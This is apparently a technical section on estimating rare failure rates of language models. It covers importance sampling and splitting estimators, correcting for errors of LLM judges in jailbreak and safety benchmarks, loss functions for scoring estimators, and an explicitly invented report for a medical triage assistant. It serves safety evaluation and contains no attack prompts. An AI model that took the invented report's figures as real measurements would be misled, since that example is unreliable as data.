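No one appears to have published a use of recentred sampling on a large language model, though it is mathematically possible for some failures. Suppose the triage prompt's embeddings receive Gaussian noise, and failure means that "routine" has a higher logit than "urgent". If the boundary is nearly flat at 4.75s, a 12,000-pass search and 540 weighted samples would together take about 30,000 TFLOPs on an 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 160 million for plain sampling. The number of dimensions may not be the main problem. The gradient-guided method of Tit and colleagues worked on standard ImageNet inputs, which have about 150,000 numbers, as many as the embeddings of 37 tokens.

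The most similar existing method is Wu and Hilton's QLD, which also finds the nearest failing point in a transformed activation space, but then recombines observed activations instead of sampling around that point. Sampling around the point would suit this setting because a single matrix multiplication turns the final activations into logits. The region where a given token has the highest logit is therefore convex, so one centre would be enough if the activations were Gaussian.

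The Gaussian assumption often fails, and the Gaussian version of GA-AMLS gave estimates that were far too low on hexadecimal prompts. Recentring the same Gaussian wouldn't fix this, because it would accurately estimate the probability under the wrong distribution. The number of centres depends on how failure is defined, and could approach the size of the vocabulary if any wrong token counts as a failure, because each wrong token has its own boundary.

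With text, there is also no Gaussian noise to recentre. The closest equivalent is to make the edits in a known failing prompt more likely. Suppose random variation changes each of 100 tokens with a probability of 1%, choosing among ten equally likely substitutes, and two particular substitutions together cause a failure. Their joint probability is 10⁻⁶. A proposal distribution that makes each of these two substitutions half the time, and leaves the other tokens to vary as before, would need only about 300 samples to estimate this probability with a 10% relative error.

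There are 495,000 possible pairs of substitutions. If one pair in 10,000 causes a failure, about 50 pairs cause failures, and sampling from a proposal distribution built around one of them will typically give an estimate of a fiftieth of the true probability. Open-ended failures probably have many more separate regions, since a harmful reply can take many forms and many different prompts can lead to it.

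## Checking and reporting an estimate

An estimated margin can be wrong because the judge misclassified replies or because the estimator missed some failures. Checking the judge comes first, because more sampling doesn't correct its mistakes.

### False alarms

Suppose a model fails in one reply out of 10,000, and the judge catches every failure but also flags one harmless reply in 1,000. In a million replies, the judge then flags 100 real failures and about 1,000 harmless replies, so the measured failure rate is about 0.0011, eleven times the true rate.

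If the judge flags a share h of real failures and a share f of harmless replies, the measured rate is

m = h·P + f·(1 − P)

Solving for P gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes for a failure rate as

P = (m − f) / (h − f)

This correction works well when failures are common. When they are rare, m and f are almost equal, and a small error in f makes the result badly wrong. In the example, estimating P to within 10% requires knowing f to within 1%. That takes about 10 million human-labeled harmless replies, according to the plain-sampling formula.

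Judging the flagged replies a second time takes far less work. A careful reader checks all 1,100 and keeps the 100 real failures. The remaining relative error is the usual 10% for a count of 100 failures.

With importance weighting, some flagged replies count for more than others. A reviewer who can't read them all should sample them at random in proportion to their weights, then multiply the estimate by the share of the sample that are real failures. For a distance margin, the reviewer only has to read the reply at the nearest failing point. This check is essential because a search guided by a judge's score tends to end at a reply the judge has wrongly flagged.

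A failure rate that stops falling as prompts get harder to break is a typical sign of false alarms. On the 20 hardest prompts in *Escaping Alignment* (2026), one judge flagged about 1.4% of replies, and almost all of those flags were false alarms.

### Missed failures

If the judge flags only half of the failures, the other 50 are among the 999,000 unflagged replies. Someone who reads 1,000 of those replies at random has a 5% chance of finding at least one failure.

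Reading the replies that the judge nearly flagged is more efficient. For *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026), a human labelled 250 replies, oversampling those just above and below the judge's threshold. The researchers then weighted each group back to its true share. Switching from the judge's labels to human ones moved the four measured failure rates by between −3.4 and +7.2 percentage points, but the main comparisons still held. An audit of this size is useful for failure rates of tens of percent, but it can't correct a rate of one in 10,000.

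Another option is to measure h on a collection of known failures and divide the estimate by it. If h is 0.2, each failure the judge finds counts as five. This assumes that the judge recognises unknown failures as often as known ones.

If the judge flags no failures, dividing by h still gives an estimate of zero. This happened in *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, where the judge caught about a fifth of the known failure patterns and reported a failure rate of 0%. The paper points out that such a result can't bound the true rate without human labels. Trials without a flag give an upper bound only if h is known, and for n trials that bound is 3/(h·n) instead of 3/n.

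A judge that misses half the failures halves the measured rate, however rare failures are. But false alarms distort the rate more as failures get rarer, so they are usually the larger problem at very low probabilities.

### Judge errors in recent safety tests

Judges' published error rates are often far too high for them to measure rare failures directly. The judge in the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) missed 16.4% of hazardous replies and flagged 37.9% of safe ones, the best balance among the candidates tested. At that false-alarm rate, a model that never failed would appear to fail about 38% of the time. The benchmark therefore grades models against a fixed reference and warns against treating its absolute rates as precise.

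Small judges can err just as badly in the other direction. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) found that all the judges it tested, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters, undercounted how often models complied with harmful requests. A judge could agree with a much larger one on nearly four fifths of replies and still produce a success rate more than twenty times too low, since high agreement is easy to reach when most replies are refusals. Counting how often the judge uses each label is a quick check, and a label that never appears is a warning sign.

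The error rates can also change between the conditions that a study compares. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a human checked a judge's verdicts on 855 pairs of replies, written with and without access to stored memories:

| | Without memories | With memories |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe according to the judge | 114 (13.3%) | 287 (33.6%) |
| Unsafe according to the human | 83 (9.7%) | 177 (20.7%) |
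| Harmless replies flagged by the judge | 4.5% | 16.5% |

The judge's labels show an increase of 20 percentage points and the human labels show 11, so almost half of the apparent effect came from the judge's errors. The judge missed very few unsafe replies, so the paper reasonably treats the reported rate for each condition as an upper bound, but these bounds don't give an upper bound on the difference between conditions.

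*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing one set of error rates for several models assumes that the judge errs equally often on all of them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that judges become less reliable when applied to a different model or defence. Anyone comparing two models should therefore label replies from both.

Human labels contain errors too. In the *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the judge and a human disagreed on 84 replies. Reviewers labeled these again without seeing either verdict, and sided with the judge on 18. But rechecking only the disagreements can only improve the judge's score, because it leaves out replies on which the judge and the human made the same mistake. A fair check also includes a random sample of the agreements.

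The final interval should include the uncertainty in h and f. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written reviews of scientific papers, does this by repeating the calculation 10,000 times, each time with a new random selection of papers and new values of h and f that are consistent with the human labels. For a language model, the equivalent is to redraw prompts with all their replies, since replies to the same prompt tend to fail together. In the reviewer study, the classifier wrongly flagged 3 of 94 negative cases, so the interval for f runs from 1.1% to 9.0%. With so few labels, a corrected rate of 1% or 2% would be hard to distinguish from zero.

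### Testing the estimator

The next check is to run the estimator on an easier version of the problem, where failures are common enough to count by plain sampling, and compare the two estimates. The easier version might add noise, lower the threshold for failure or use more vulnerable prompts. A clear disagreement usually indicates a programming error, wrong importance weights or poor settings.

Angell and colleagues used this check on their choice of proposal. They compared estimates from 500 weighted replies at several steering strengths with the results of 10,000 plain replies. The proposal that their pilot had selected gave the smallest error for every model. The reference is uncertain too: even ten failures in 10,000 replies leave a 95% interval from 0.048% to 0.18%. (The paper misprints the upper end as 0.018%.)

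A method that is accurate on common failures may not be accurate on rare ones, but a small plain sample can still expose a serious underestimate. If the estimate is one in a million and 10,000 plain trials produce a failure, the estimate is probably too low, because a correct estimate would imply only about a 1% chance of seeing a failure in that many trials.

The importance weights provide two more checks. Their average over all samples, including those that didn't fail, should be close to 1, because the original probabilities add up to 1. A very different average may mean that the two models used different temperatures or split the text into different tokens. For long replies, the average can also be far below 1 because a few rare replies account for most of the total weight.

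The second check is to remove the failing sample with the largest weight and recompute the estimate. If the estimate falls by half, it depends heavily on one sample, and its standard error is unreliable. For splitting, the corresponding check is to double the number of moves per level. If the estimate changes by more than its usual variation between runs, the particles probably hadn't moved far enough apart.

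Repeating a run with a new random seed reveals only random error. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated runs of GA-AMLS, Parulekar and Liu's splitting method for activations, gave similar estimates even when those estimates were far too low. The share of accepted moves in those runs was also close to ideal.

Changing the method's assumptions was more informative. In the test on hexadecimal prompts, the standard version made one severe underestimate, which disappeared when Parulekar and Liu let extreme values occur in many coordinates at once. The equivalent for importance weighting is to repeat the estimate with a proposal built from different failures. For splitting, it is to use a different score or different starting points. When two estimates disagree, the lower one has usually missed some failures, unless the higher one depends on a few very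 large weights.

### Failures the sample never reached

No calculation on the samples alone can reveal a failing region if no sample landed in it. Suppose two models differ only in a region B, where the second one fails. If no sample lands in B, both models produce the same data, and therefore the same estimate, variance and effective sample size.

Evidence about B has to come from another source, such as user reports or a separate search. With importance weighting, one known failure is enough for a useful test, because its weight can be calculated even if the proposal never produced it. Suppose the failing samples have weights of about 10⁻⁶ and a known failure has a weight of 0.5. Then the proposal almost never produces that kind of failure, and the estimate may be leaving out a large part of P. A normal weight is some evidence that the proposal covers that kind of failure, but not that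 it covers others.

An estimate of zero usually means only that the estimator found no failures. Wu and Hilton's importance-weighting methods often returned zero for tokens that had appeared in the much larger reference run.

A weighted run without failures is also weaker evidence than a plain run of the same size. If a plain run of n samples finds no failures, the upper bound on P is 3/n. For a defensive mixture that draws a share λ of its samples from the original distribution, no weight exceeds 1/λ, so the bound is 3/(λn). With λ = 0.1 and 1,000 samples, that is 3%, compared with 0.3% for plain sampling. Without a limit on the weights, the run gives no upper bound on P, and the report should state only that the run found no failures in n samples.

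### Scoring estimators against known answers

When the true probabilities are known, a loss function can measure how well an estimator does on a set of test problems. The ordinary squared error is unsuitable, because it barely distinguishes an estimate of 10⁻⁶ from one of 10⁻⁹. Wu and Hilton instead use the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio of the true probability P to the estimate P̂:

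loss = P/P̂ − ln(P/P̂) − 1

If P is 10⁻⁶, an estimate of 10⁻⁷ has a loss of 10 − 2.30 − 1 = 6.70, while an estimate of 10⁻⁵ has a loss of 0.1 + 2.30 − 1 = 1.40. The loss from underestimating by a factor of ten is therefore almost five times the loss from overestimating by the same factor.

The Itakura–Saito loss is a proper scoring rule, so reporting the average of one's beliefs minimises the expected loss. Suppose the evidence makes failure probabilities of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁷ equally likely. The best estimate to report is then their average, about 5 × 10⁻⁶. Under squared error on a logarithmic scale, the best estimate would be 10⁻⁶, which understates the expected number of failures by a factor of five.

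The Itakura–Saito loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, which is why Wu and Hilton had to adjust their estimates before scoring them. Parulekar and Liu's Shifted-Power Bregman (SPB) loss stays finite without that adjustment:

loss = P^(α−2) · ∫ (t − P)·(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from P to P̂

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite at zero, and α sets the penalty for underestimates. With α = 2 and ε = 0, this is the Itakura–Saito loss. Ignoring ε, the losses for tenfold errors are:

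| α | Tenfold underestimate | Tenfold overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| 2 | 6.70 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 40.5 | 0.41 |

The loss for an estimate of zero depends heavily on ε. With α = 1.5 and the ε the paper pairs with it, the loss is about 1,065 when the true probability is 10⁻⁶ but only 30 when it is 10⁻⁹. Scores for methods that often return zero therefore reflect the choice of ε as much as the methods. Parulekar and Liu also include an optional setting that gives rarer failures more weight in the average.

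#### When the ranking reverses

Parulekar and Liu compared GA-AMLS with QLD, which recombines parts of recorded activations. The average losses, where lower is better, were:

| Model | QLD, α = 1.5 | GA-AMLS, α = 1.5 | QLD, α = 2 | GA-AMLS, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 67 | 17 | 8 | 670 |
| 2 layers | 54 | 51 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 layers | 47 | 28 | 857 | 4,547 |

GA-AMLS has a lower loss than QLD when underestimates and overestimates are penalised equally, but a higher loss when underestimates are penalised more (α = 2). QLD mostly overestimates, which α = 2 penalises only lightly. GA-AMLS is closer to the true value on average, but it occasionally gives an estimate that is far too low, and a few of these account for most of its average loss at α = 2.

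Averages also hide differences between types of prompt. The near tie between GA-AMLS and QLD for the 2-layer model at α = 1.5 comes entirely from hexadecimal prompts. On the other seven types, GA-AMLS has an average loss of 19 and QLD has 52. Which method is better also depends on how rare the token is. For the 2-layer and 4-layer models, QLD was better on tokens with probabilities above about 5 × 10⁻⁷, even at α = 1.5.

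Wu and Hilton's importance-weighting methods did worse than both in this comparison, although they had beaten QLD in the original study. The new comparison penalises the methods' zero estimates instead of adjusting them. Parulekar and Liu also fixed an error in the public QLD code, which improved QLD's results.

Anyone choosing between estimators should therefore decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate before looking at the scores. An estimator that tends to overestimate may be the better choice for deciding whether to release a model, where a missed risk could be catastrophic. An estimator with lower bias is more useful for predicting the number of failures or comparing two models. Parulekar and Liu suggest α = 1.5 for comparing methods, about 2 for product safety, and 3 to 6 for audits of catastrophic risks.

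QLD tends to overestimate, but its estimates aren't upper bounds. On hexadecimal prompts with the 2-layer model, its average loss at α = 2 was about 14,600. Even a 10,000-fold overestimate gives a loss of only about 8, so some of its estimates must have been far too low.

### A model report

A reader needs enough detail to repeat the measurement and to see what the result doesn't cover. The following report on the triage assistant is invented, but its numbers are consistent with one another:

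| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Result | Failure probability of 2.0 in 100,000 |
| Status | Estimate, not a bound |
| Model | Named version, 8 billion parameters, temperature 0 |
| Failure | The logit of "routine" exceeds that of "urgent" for a patient with chest pain who needs urgent care |
| Distribution | Twelve patient details, drawn independently with the frequencies in one hospital's records |
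| Access | Output logits |
| Method | Importance weighting with a learned proposal and a defensive mixture (λ = 0.1), 20,000 final samples |
| Judge check | Doctors reviewed 200 failures, drawn in proportion to weight, and confirmed 192; the raw estimate of 2.1 in 100,000 was multiplied by 0.96 |
| 95% interval | 1.8 to 2.2 in 100,000, covering sampling error and the doctors' review but not missed failing regions |
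| Weights | Effective sample size 400; the largest weight supplies 2% of the estimate |
| Other searches | A second proposal, built from different failures, gave a raw estimate of 2.3 in 100,000; 12 failures found by staff had ordinary weights |
| Plain sampling | 3 failures in 100,000 trials, for a 95% upper bound of 7.8 in 100,000 |
| Budget | 240,000 forward passes, including pilots and checks, or 384,000 TFLOPs |
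| Not covered | Other symptoms, dependence between patient details, and users who choose their wording to cause a failure |

The narrow interval is reliable only if the proposals reached all the important failures. The upper bound from plain sampling does not depend on this, so reporting both lets a cautious reader use the bound.

For a distance margin, the report should state how the size of the change is measured, where the change enters the model, and which solver was used, with its library, settings and number of restarts. The result is an upper bound if a person has confirmed the failure. For a compute margin, the report should give the search method, the target chance of success, and whether the operation count includes the judge's operations. If the search fails, the result is "no failure found within this budget", followed by the number of operations used.
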